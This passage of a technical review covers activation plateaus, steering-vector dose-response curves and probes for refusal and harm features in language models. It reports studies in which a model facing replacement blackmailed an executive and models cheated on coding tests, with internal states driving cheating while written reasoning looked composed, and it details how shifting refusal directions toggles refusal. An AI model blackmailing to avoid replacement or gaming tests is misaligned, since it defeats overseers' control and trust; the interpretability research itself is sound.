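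The same calculation predicts a plateau. This hidden state has a norm of about 100, so turning it by 10 degrees adds a vector of length 17. A turn toward a random direction changes each feature's reading by only about 0.3, while a turn toward one absent feature raises that feature's reading by the full 17, well above the cutoff.

In models with normalization, the cutoff would apply to a feature's strength relative to the norm of the whole activation. As that norm grows through the network, the feature's relative strength falls, so it could pass the filter in an early layer and fail a similar one later without losing any raw strength.

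Theoretical work explains why a network would need such a filter. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) presents networks that compute with overlapping features and include an error-correction circuit to limit interference. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) notes that an earlier design worked for only one layer because errors accumulated, and presents a design that removes the errors and works at any depth. These networks were built by hand, so the results don't prove that trained language models do the same.

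### Testing whether feature directions are special

If models filter noise to protect particular features, a push along one feature direction should affect later layers more than an equally large push spread over two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, mainly using Gemma-2-9B. They rotated the last token's state at layer 2 and measured how far its state at the second-to-last layer moved, taking the median over 30 five-token snippets of web text.

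Their main measure is the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest angle at which this movement exceeds a threshold T. For each pair of directions, they found the largest movement each direction could cause alone and set T to half the smaller value. The threshold is the researchers' choice, and it lies well up the steep part of the curve. They could not use one T for all directions because sensitivity varied too much, by a factor of up to about 70 when they measured the change in predictions. If the model has thresholds for features, they probably differ widely between features.

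For a pair such as wealth and gender, they measured the breaking angle along each direction alone and along many mixtures. Let x and y be the sizes of the push along the two directions when a mixture breaks the plateau, and let x₁ and y₁ be the sizes needed along each direction alone. They fitted the curve

(x/x₁)ᵖ + (y/y₁)ᵖ = 1

This is a superellipse, and its exponent p determines how much harder it is to break the plateau with a mixture. If x₁ and y₁ are equal, p = 2 gives a circle. Only the total length of the push then matters, so a mixture works as well as a single feature. As p grows, the circle bulges toward a square, in which the plateau breaks only when the push along one of the two features reaches that feature's own threshold. An even mixture needs to be longer than a single-feature push by a factor of

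2^(1/2 − 1/p)

which is 1 for p = 2, about 1.12 for p = 3, and about 1.41 for a square.

With p = 2, a model can't be more sensitive to all its features than to all their mixtures. If it is more sensitive to some features than to others, a mixture of two high-sensitivity features causes a larger response than the lowest-sensitivity feature does alone. If it is equally sensitive to all of them, it is just as sensitive to every direction between them. A response with p = 2 also can't have more independent sensitive directions than the hidden state has dimensions, and superposition requires more features than that.

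Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of candidate features. Contrastive directions are differences between mean hidden states over matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO directions come from a search for vectors that change the activations in later layers as much as possible. SAE directions are the directions of very active sparse autoencoder features. The controls were random directions, principal components (the directions along which hidden states vary most), and average differences between randomly paired prompts.

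| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra length for an even mixture, at median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 5% |
| SAE | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 3% |
| Random pairs of prompts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | under 1% |
| PCA | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | none |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | under 1% |

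Directions from random pairs are the most informative control because they differ from contrastive directions only in that the paired prompts share no concept. When the team gradually turned contrastive directions toward random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. For contrastive directions, p was also near 2.3 in five other models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. The average stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when the team changed the layers, text, threshold or response measure.

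The models do seem to treat these directions differently, but the difference is small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture needs to be only about 5% longer than a push along a single feature to have the same effect. The true difference may be larger, because contrastive directions only approximate the model's own features. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. This network has only two layers and on-off features, so the result may not carry over to language models. Even a p of 3.4 would mean only about 15% extra length.

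A high p doesn't prove that a direction is a feature, either. In early experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

### Plateaus without a filter for each feature

A plateau could also form without superposition. Slightly different wordings usually call for the same next word, so training rewards a model for giving nearly the same output to nearby hidden states. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that this general robustness could cause plateaus. They also suggest that later layers might move unusual states back toward those that text normally produces, without comparing each feature with a threshold. Neither explanation alone predicts that p is above 2 for contrastive directions and about 2 for the controls.

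Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found evidence that later layers move states back after a small change. They rotated hidden states through a full circle and measured how fast the output changed at each angle. Where the output changes slowly, the layers bring neighboring states closer together, and the paper calls such an area a basin. In Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, real states lay in separate basins, with barriers between them where the output changed quickly. Artificial states with the same mean and covariance generally shared a basin. The barrier between a random pair of real states was higher than the barrier between a random pair of artificial states at least 93.8% of the time.

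Giglemiani and colleagues found that in GPT-2, hidden states assembled from SAE features don't have plateaus like those of real states. This result fits a simple feature filter least well. If the model only compared each feature with its own threshold, and SAE features were the ones it used, the assembled states should have had similar plateaus. Either the SAE misses some of the model's features or the plateau depends on how features combine.

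### How injected signals fade

A plateau describes the response at the end of the network. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, followed a change from layer to layer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They added a concept vector to the hidden states of one sentence and compared the result with an ordinary run. At each later layer, they projected the difference between the two runs onto the added vector v:

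remaining strength = ⟨h(changed) − h(ordinary), v⟩ / ‖v‖

The projection decayed exponentially over the following layers, and the cosine between the changed and ordinary states rose back toward 1.

Norm growth can't explain the falling projection, because it lowers a feature's relative strength but doesn't change its raw strength. Later blocks must have written updates that pointed partly against the added vector. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that neighboring layers systematically counteract each other's updates on nearly all tokens in five of seven major families of open models. Some of the fall in projection may therefore be part of normal processing.

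The model can also keep the information in another form. In a version of the experiment with five sentences, Hahami and colleagues used the last token's hidden state to predict which sentence they had changed. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, but their accuracy rose from 28% at layer 4 to 72% at layer 20. So information about the injection was reaching the last token over much the same layers in which the original signal faded.

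Two other papers suggest that added signals change direction as they pass through the layers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that the effect of an early steering vector soon became nearly orthogonal to the vectors that steer later layers. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), the effects of 18 concept vectors all increasingly aligned with a single direction associated with detecting the injection. Someone who tracks only the original direction could mistake this change for a loss of information.

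### Whether models can judge the strength of an injection

Hahami and colleagues also tested whether the model could compare injection strengths. They added the same vector to two sentences with different coefficients and asked which sentence had the stronger "injected thought". Then they swapped the coefficients to cancel out any preference for one position or sentence. With coefficients of 3 and 7 at layer 3, the model was right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was the best result among many combinations of layers and coefficients. Coefficients of 2 and 6 gave 73% at the same layer, and accuracy averaged 47% for injections at layers 15 to 30.

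The model can therefore compare two injections under some conditions, but this doesn't show that it can report how strong one injection is. Its apparent ability to detect an injection was an artifact of a greater tendency to answer "yes". Its adjusted accuracy was 97.3% for the strongest injection at the first layer, but that injection made it more likely, by almost exactly the same amount, to answer "yes" to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

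Hahami and colleagues say the failure at later layers occurs partly because too few layers remain to process the signal and partly because the signal decays. The first reason is plausible, but the second is less so, because a signal injected late has fewer layers in which to decay. They also used the same coefficients at every layer. Since hidden-state norms tend to grow with depth, a late injection was probably a smaller relative change, which could explain some of the failure.

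### Refusal and the limits of the evidence

Finlayson and colleagues found the closest link between plateaus and a safety feature when they examined the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Along this direction, many tokens in the model's responses had two basins near them, one on the compliance side and one on the refusal side. Tokens from an answer to "Why is the sky blue?" lay in the compliance basin, and tokens from a refusal to explain how to poison someone lay in the refusal basin. When the researchers moved only the first token of the sky answer into the refusal basin, the model refused, and later tokens tended to lie on the refusal side too.

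This is what we'd expect if refusal has a threshold, but the demonstration used only a few prompts and doesn't establish how often harmful requests that a model answers lie just short of the boundary. The boundary may also vary between states. When the same team steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese on general web text, the model produced Chinese tokens 77.9% of the time when the push was chosen separately for each state, and 74.8% of the time with the best fixed push.

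Most of the other evidence for thresholds comes from early layers and from prompts of five to ten tokens. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim included refusal and honesty among their 33 contrastive directions, but they pooled the results over pairs of directions and measured changes in hidden states, not refusals. Their experiments also start from the hidden states that ordinary text produces and push away from them. A harmful request naturally produces a different state, which may have its own plateau. So the strength needed to trigger a refusal may differ between harmless and harmful prompts.

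No experiment described here shows that a particular safety feature is below its threshold when a model answers a harmful request. To test this, researchers could measure the strength of the refusal feature on harmful requests that the model answers, then raise it in small steps. At each step, they would need a graded measure, such as how much higher the model scores refusal words than compliance words. Counting refusals wouldn't be enough, because an answer can switch abruptly to a refusal even if the underlying scores change in proportion to the feature's strength.

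## How behavior changes as a steered feature is made stronger

Steering a model with increasing coefficients is a dose-response experiment, like giving groups of patients different amounts of a drug. The coefficient is the dose, and the response can be the probability of a word, the share of answers that express a concept, or the rate of some harmful act.

It is best to measure responses that vary by degree. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures the gap between a model's scores for two possible answers and averages it over a test set at each of seven steering multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. It also counts the prompts on which steering moves the gap in the wrong direction, because the average can rise even when steering backfires on some prompts.

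### Why most tokens rise and then fall

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out what the curve should look like in a very simple model with no layers. The model stores one vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to score every possible next token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each concept is a separate set of tokens, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. After training, the model matches the next-token probabilities in the data perfectly.

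The steering vector v is the difference of means between contexts that express the target concept and contexts that don't, kept at its original length. The effect of adding αv then follows in four steps:

1. Multiplying by W is linear, so adding αv to h adds αWv to the scores.
2. Wv is the average score vector after concept contexts minus the average after the other contexts.
3. In a perfectly trained model, a token's score is the logarithm of its true probability, plus a constant that all tokens in that context share.
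4. The shared constants cancel in the softmax, so steering in effect adds αM(z) to the score of token z, where

M(z) = average of log p(z) after concept contexts − average of log p(z) after other contexts

The paper calls M(z) the token's log-odds. It is positive for tokens that are more likely after concept contexts. The steered probability is therefore proportional to

p(z) · exp(αM(z))

and dividing by the sum of this quantity over all tokens gives the probability itself.

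Suppose there are only three tokens, with starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80 and M values of 2, 1 and 0. The first two belong to the target concept. The last column shows how much the prediction loss rises, assuming the starting probabilities are correct.

| α | Token with M = 2 | Token with M = 1 | Token with M = 0 | Target concept | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
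| 1 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 2.87 |

The middle token's probability rises to about 0.51 at α = 2 and falls back to 0.25 at α = 4, even though the token belongs to the concept and steering keeps increasing its weight. At first it takes probability from the common token, which has M = 0. Later it loses probability to the token with M = 2, whose weight grows by a factor of 7.4 with each unit of α, compared with 2.7 for the middle token.

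In general, a token's probability rises as long as its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average increases with α, so it eventually exceeds the M of every token except those with the highest M. The probabilities of tokens with the highest M keep rising, those of tokens with the lowest M keep falling, and all others rise to a single peak and then fall. Tokens outside the concept peak at a lower α than tokens inside it. The α at which a token peaks also depends on the context, so a value that works well for one prompt can be too high for another.

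### The sigmoid and the cost in accuracy

The concept's total probability follows a simpler pattern, rising steadily from 0.20 to 0.98 in the table. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the target concept's probability always rises, and they describe the curve as a sigmoid, an S-shape that is flat at both ends.

The steady rise is the substantive part of this result. The theorem's formula is a hyperbolic tangent (a standard S-shaped function) of a quantity that itself depends on α. Any probability between 0 and 1 can be written that way, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee an S-shaped curve. How close the curve comes to a standard sigmoid depends on how much M varies within the concept and outside it. In a standard sigmoid, each unit of α would add a constant amount to the logarithm of the concept's odds. The example comes fairly close, with each unit adding between 1.1 and 1.6.

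The probabilities of other concepts can rise before they fall. If a concept contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest M, its probability goes to zero at extreme coefficients. This limit follows from the paper's formula, although the paper's text describes it as a return to the unsteered value.

The third result concerns cross-entropy, the average prediction loss. For small α,

added loss ≈ ½ · α² · (variance of M, averaged over contexts)

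In the example, the variance is 0.186, so α = 0.1 adds about 0.001 to the loss and α = 0.2 adds about 0.004. Small values of α barely raise the loss, but doubling a small α quadruples the increase.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily makes the model worse overall. This follows from their assumption that training is perfect, since any change to a perfect predictor increases its loss. But steering could make a model better at refusing harmful requests while making it slightly worse at predicting web text.

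### Tests on eleven models

Real models have many layers and normalize their hidden states, so the theory might not apply to them. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested it on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered toward twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, sycophancy and mathematics.

The rise and fall of individual tokens appeared across models and concepts. When the team steered Gemma, Qwen and other models strongly at middle or late layers, the dominant tokens were mostly related to the concept, such as "ecstatic" for joy. This happened less often at early layers. The results supported the predicted shape better than the explanation based on M. The dominant tokens generally had the most extreme M values only when the team steered the final layer.

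Prediction loss formed the expected U-shape around α = 0 but leveled off at large coefficients, whereas in the simple model it would keep growing. The difference comes from normalization. Later blocks take normalized states as input, so their updates stay limited in size while αv keeps growing. Eventually the final state points almost exactly along v, and the model makes the same prediction whatever the prompt was.

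The evidence for the sigmoid is weaker. At each steering strength, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts and asked another model, Gemma 3 12B, to judge whether the concept was present. They describe the sigmoid prediction as "more often true than false". Curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, and early layers were the most problematic. One curve, for a Gemma model steered toward evil, rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. Most of that rise disappeared when the researchers gave the judge clearer instructions.

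The judge also accepted any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense, so a model that only repeated "happiness" would get the top score for joy. This may explain why *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a different curve. It scored trait expression, coherence and relevance separately at coefficients from 1 to 20. Trait expression peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then declined, while coherence and relevance dropped throughout. A minority of traits, mostly related to formatting or style, benefited from stronger steering.

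*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) divides the range of steering coefficients using three points: the flip point, where behavior changes; the sweet spot; and the collapse point, where the output breaks down. For a safety feature, the distance between the flip point and the collapse point matters most. If they are close together, a coefficient large enough to make the model refuse one request may produce nonsense on another.

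### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In the examples so far, steering changed a model's words and topics. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering also changes choices and misbehavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic production model.

The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the hidden states over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the directions along which hidden states vary most in emotionally neutral text, leaving one vector per emotion.

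These vectors activate to different degrees on ordinary prompts. When a user says they have taken Tylenol, the "afraid" vector activates more strongly as the stated dose rises from safe to life-threatening, while the "calm" vector activates less. Only the number differs between the prompts, so the "afraid" vector must be tracking what the number means.

The team gives steering doses as a fraction of the average norm of the hidden states at that layer, so a dose of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as a typical state. For the earlier example state, with norm 20 and strength 4, this dose would add 10d and raise relative strength from 0.20 to 0.58.

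They used this steering strength to test the model's preferences among 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. They gave each activity a score in Elo, the rating system used in chess, based on the model's choices between pairs of activities. Then they steered on the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, a gain of 212 means the model would choose an activity about 77% of the time over one it had previously rated equally.

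The team also tested misbehavior, including in a set of scenarios where the model acts as an email assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive responsible is having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the company's summary of the research, reports that an early, unreleased version of the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time without steering. The released version rarely does this. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail.

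A moderate dose of the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but at a high dose blackmail became less common, and the model instead told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its own leverage. Blackmail resembles the middle token in the example, which is replaced at high doses by a more extreme alternative. Someone who tracked only the blackmail rate might conclude that a high dose of anger was safer than a moderate one.

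In another test, the model faced programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered cheating. Steering with "desperate" increased cheating, and steering with "calm" reduced it. Weakening "calm" led to outbursts in capital letters as well as cheating. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. So a feature can be strong enough to change behavior without leaving any sign in the text.

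*Gemotions*, an informal replication on the open model Gemma4-31B, found effects that were in the same direction but much smaller. At a coefficient of 0.05, the blackmail rate ranged from 82% with calm added to 91% with calm subtracted, compared with 86% without steering. With 100 trials per condition, the nine-point gap is just under two standard errors, so chance could explain it. The unsteered rate was also so high that it had little room to rise.

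### How finely SAE features can be steered

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested how reliably SAE features steer the open model Llama 3.1 8B, using published SAEs for all 32 layers. Basic steering worked. The unsteered model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, and steering with a coffee feature at a coefficient of 2 changed the drink to coffee. A more abstract feature for regret and sadness turned cheerful prompts into melancholy stories at a coefficient of 10.

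Other features responded less predictably to changes in dose:

| Feature, by its automatic label | Coefficient | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 0 | Baseball |
| Tennis | 1 | Soccer, then basketball |
| Tennis | 2 | Tennis, then other sports |
| Effects of coffee on health | 5 | Coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | 6 | Tea, then coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | 8 | Tea, then coffee, with faulty grammar |
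| Pigeons and airborne topics | 2, 5 and 10 | American robin |

Ronge and colleagues find it puzzling that the model's answer changes from baseball to soccer before it changes to tennis. The theory of steering strength may explain this. If strengthening the tennis feature raises the probability of soccer a little and of tennis a lot, and tennis starts out much less likely, the probability of soccer will peak first, as the middle token's did. But the result could also be an accident of sampling. The team generated text with a fixed random seed, so a small change in the probabilities could have switched the answer from one popular sport to another. Sampling many answers at each coefficient would show whether soccer becomes more likely.

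Steering can also fail at any coefficient if the feature's label is wrong. A late-layer feature labeled "references to coffee" actually responds to the letters "coff", so someone using it to control talk about coffee would be steering the wrong thing. When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and wrote words such as "casket".

The useful range also varied between features. Some worked at a strength of 2, while others had little effect below 10. Steering early layers tended to produce chaotic output, and steering late layers did little. Earlier work at Anthropic found that coefficients between −5 and 5 hardly affected a model's exam scores. Ronge and colleagues object that this doesn't prove the features do anything within that range, since a feature with no effect would give the same result.

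These examples were selected, so we can't use them to estimate how often SAE steering fails. Ronge and colleagues argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to rely on the method for safety. That seems right for a control that someone sets once and leaves running, but less so for one that developers test on many prompts before using it.

### Choosing a coefficient

Steering coefficients are hard to compare across papers because their units differ. A coefficient of 1 can mean one unit of length, the gap between two group averages, the feature's highest recorded activation, or the average norm of a hidden state. Even within one model, a fixed coefficient makes a smaller change relative to the hidden state in later layers, because the hidden state's norm grows.

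A common remedy is to set the coefficient in proportion to the layer's norm:

α = s · (average norm at that layer)

where s is the relative dose, the unit Sofroniew and colleagues use, and the feature direction has length 1. The table compares this with a fixed coefficient of 6. The angles assume that the added vector is at right angles to the state.

| Average norm at the layer | Relative dose with α = 6 | Resulting turn | α needed for a relative dose of 0.3 |
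|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 16.7° | 6 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 6.8° | 15 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 3.4° | 30 |

The average should again leave out the few tokens with enormous norms. Steering several layers at once increases the total dose, because the residual stream carries each addition forward. If later layers don't cancel any of it, a dose of 0.05 at each of ten layers adds up to roughly 0.5.

Scaling a steering vector by the activation norm turns the activation by the same angle at every layer, but it doesn't make the effect on behavior equal. Later layers may be far more sensitive to one feature than to another, and their sensitivity can change with training. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* compared base models with the assistants trained from them. Assistant training made steering 1.21 times as effective in Gemma-2 and 1.33 times as effective in Llama-3.2,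 but made no real difference in Qwen2.5.

Choosing a coefficient therefore requires some search, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest doing in two steps. The first step is to find the largest coefficient that doesn't make the output degenerate, for example into the same answer for every prompt. The second is to search below that limit for the coefficient that produces the most of the concept without raising prediction loss beyond a set amount.

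### What steering can show about normal behavior

Suppose that strengthening a direction d makes a model refuse more often. It is tempting to conclude that the model's ordinary refusals depend on the strength of d. That conclusion needs three further premises:

- Steering produces hidden states similar to those the model reaches on its own.
- The model itself uses d for this behavior.
- In ordinary use, the strength of d varies over the range that the experiment tested.

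These premises matter for deciding whether a model answered a harmful request because a feature was too weak. Someone who only wants more refusals doesn't need them, as long as the side effects are acceptable.

### Whether steered states resemble natural ones

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared natural hidden states with states altered by three common techniques: moving states along a difference of means, replacing them with SAE reconstructions, and swapping parts of them between prompts. All three produced states outside the natural distribution, even when the model behaved as intended.

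Combining values that each occur naturally can easily produce a state outside the natural range. For example, suppose the natural states for some concept fill a disc of radius 1. A state with the horizontal position of the disc's rightmost point and the vertical position of its topmost point lies 1.41 from the center, outside the disc.

Straight-line steering has a similar problem if natural states lie on a curve, as the states for days of the week do in some models. The midpoint of a straight line between opposite points on a circle is the center, which doesn't correspond to any day. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) presents a method that moves states along the curve instead.

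Grant and colleagues call leaving the natural distribution harmless if later layers ignore the unnatural part of the state. They call it "pernicious" if it activates pathways that natural states don't use, because these pathways may produce the behavior the researcher expected. A steered refusal could come about this way, and it would not be evidence about ordinary refusals. The altered state may also change behavior in ways the experiment doesn't measure.

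Researchers can check whether steering keeps a model's internal states within their natural range. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for interventions that changed how confident Gemma 3 said it was. The altered states had cosines above 0.99 with the originals and norms 0.91 to 1.10 times as large. Natural states at the same positions had cosines with each other mostly between 0.997 and 1, and norm ratios between 0.90 and 1.11. The altered norms were therefore within the natural range, but some of the cosines may not have been, since 0.99 is a looser limit than 0.997.

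In a control, the same interventions at the next token moved the states about as far from normal but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption can't explain the result. Still, these checks don't fully establish that the states were natural, because a state can have a normal length and angle while one of its features is far stronger than usual.

### Whether the model uses the same direction

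In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a task to test whether a model uses an edited value. They trained language models to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the model's activations but left the written text unchanged.

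If the model uses the edited value, it should apply the next move to the new state. It did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match. So the edit changed a value the model was computing with and didn't just push the model toward a particular answer.

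They then steered the same model with a function vector, which averages the outputs of the attention heads that contribute most to a task. In the first version of the task, this produced the intended next state on 64% of new examples, compared with 80% for the direct edit. But the two changes had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25, and at most 13% of the steering vector's squared length lay in the subspace that held the hidden bit. The two methods therefore produced similar behavior through largely different changes, though later layers might have converted one change into the other.

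A test that takes less work is to compare the steering vector with other directions of equal length. Shih and colleagues did this with a Llama model on English-to-Spanish translation and a Qwen model on turning verbs into the past tense. The models saw examples with mismatched answers, and steering had to restore the correct task. In the table, 1 is the effect of replacing the last token's state, at the chosen layer and every later one, with its state from a correct prompt.

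| Direction, all at equal length | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own function vector | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Three other meaningful directions | 0.09 or less | 0.61 to 0.67 |
| Random direction | 0.09 or less | 0.18 |

In Llama, only the task's own vector worked. In Qwen, other meaningful directions, including one from a different task, worked slightly better than the task's own vector. With only a random control, the Qwen vector would have looked specific to its task.

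Another test suggests that part of the effect acts on particular words. When the researchers changed which labels counted as correct, unsteered models adapted, but the steering effect stayed partly tied to the old labels instead of reversing to match. This fits the theory of steering strength, in which adding a vector simply raises the scores of certain tokens. For refusal, the equivalent would be a vector that makes "I can't" more likely without changing how the model classifies the request.

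The emotion study offers better evidence that the model uses the steered directions. Sofroniew and colleagues first measured, without steering, how closely each emotion's activation tracked the model's preferences. The correlation was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". Across 35 emotions, these correlations predicted the size and sign of the steering effects (r = 0.85). We'd expect this if the model uses these directions when it chooses. But the emotion vectors differ most between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, so the model may be responding to that general difference and not to bliss or hostility in particular.

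Failed steering is also hard to interpret. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that some traits seemed impossible to steer with the standard method but responded to a vector taken from a related, fine-tuned model. It also argues that the effect of steering a trait depends on how strongly training has already established that trait, so steering isn't like moving a slider.

### Whether natural strengths reach the tested doses

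A steering vector can point in the right direction and still be much longer than any natural change. Shih and colleagues compared the last token's state between matched prompts with correct and mismatched examples. The typical difference had length 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The steering vectors that worked had length 210.80 in Qwen, 77 times as long, and 20.22 in Llama, 26 times as long. Shrinking them to natural size reduced their effects from 0.54 to 0.007 in Qwen and from 0.82 to 0.017 in Llama.

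An activation plateau could explain why such small pushes do so little, but we can explain these results without one. If the effect were proportional to the dose, we'd expect 0.54/77, or 0.007, in Qwen, which is what the team measured. In Llama we'd expect about 0.03, and the measured effect was somewhat smaller.

Size only partly explains the weak effect. The researchers also replaced the last token's whole state at that layer with its natural state from the correct prompt, and that had almost no effect either (0.014 in Qwen and −0.015 in Llama). The correct prompt must therefore influence the answer largely through other tokens or later layers. Natural variation at the steered position may not matter much for these tasks, regardless of how the model responds to a large push there. Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so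 other features may behave differently.

Other steering experiments also go far beyond natural differences. In tests of their theory, Taimeskhanov and colleagues raised the steering coefficient to 200, although a coefficient of 1 already adds the full difference between the model's average state in texts with the concept and its average state in texts without it. Their curves are good evidence about the effects of extreme steering, but only the part near zero can be used to draw conclusions about ordinary text.

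Removing a feature usually keeps its strength closer to the natural range than adding a large amount does. If the refusal feature is already near zero on harmless requests, setting it to zero on a harmful request gives it a strength that is common in normal use. The model's internal state as a whole may still be unusual, because the rest of it continues to indicate a harmful request.

For a feature such as refusal, researchers could plot two curves on the same axes. One would show how often the model refuses at each natural strength, across many ordinary and harmful requests. The other would show how often it refuses when steering sets the feature to those strengths. If the feature's strength drives refusal, the curves should roughly agree wherever they overlap. In Karne's harm readings, the harmful requests that the model answered and those it refused were only about two to four standard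 deviations apart, so a test of whether the model answered because its harm signal was weak would need to add no more than that to the signal.

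## Features that a probe detects but behavior does not follow

When a probe finds a harm feature in a model that still answers the harmful request, the feature may be too weak to cause a refusal. It is also possible that the model's answer does not depend on the feature, in which case strengthening it would not change the answer.

### Encoded and used information

A probe can succeed partly by memorizing its training examples. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a check for this that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. They gave every word a random label, trained a probe to predict these labels, and compared its accuracy with that of a probe for a real linguistic property. Accuracy alone can understate the difference. In one case from Voita and Titov (2020), accuracy was 97.5% for the real labels and 91.9% for the random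 ones, but transmitting the labels to someone who already had the hidden states took 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 for the random ones.

Measuring how easily a probe can extract information doesn't show that the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether the model uses a property by removing it from the hidden states and measuring how much worse the model becomes at its main task. In its experiments, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing a property hurt performance.

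Removing a feature to test whether it affects behavior can also mislead. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that with the older removal method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the target property in two of three cases. The newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, avoided this problem. A removal that changes nothing is still weak evidence that the feature has no role in behavior. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* that inactive refusal features can become active when others are removed.

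Information about harm is often easy to read in parts of a model that don't control refusal. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) compared three forms of the same prompts and could tell them apart from the first layer on. A similar measurement predicted refusal well only from layer 31 on, with an AUC (the chance that a random positive case gets a higher reading than a random negative one) above 0.95. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) studied Falcon-Mamba, a language model without attention, and found harm readable in an internal quantity that did not control refusal. The reverse can also happen. In Pythia-410M, a token's norm was a poor guide to its part of speech, yet random changes to the norm damaged subject-verb agreement.

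Nor does accuracy measure strength. If the readings of two groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation s, the best cutoff gives

accuracy = Φ(difference between the means / 2s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. Accuracy therefore depends only on the ratio of the difference to the spread. The table compares two made-up harm features in a model that refuses only when the strength exceeds 6.

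| Feature | Harmless mean | Harmful mean | Standard deviation | Probe accuracy | Harmful requests above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint but consistent | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 97.7% | None |
| Strong | 1 | 9 | 2 | 97.7% | 93% |

A direction can control behavior even if hidden states vary little along it, provided later layers are sensitive to it. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction ranked in the lowest tenth by variance, but removing it cut refusals from 25% to zero. The moral direction with the highest variance had almost no effect on refusal or moral judgment.

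### Four explanations and their tests

Four explanations could account for a model that answers a harmful request although a probe detects harm.

| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is too weak | Raise it to the strength it has on requests the model refuses | The model refuses |
| Another signal opposes it | Remove the parts of the model that push toward answering | The model refuses, with no boost to the feature |
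| It is absent at the token where the model decides | Measure it there, then copy it in from a refused request | The reading is as low as on harmless requests, and the copy produces a refusal |
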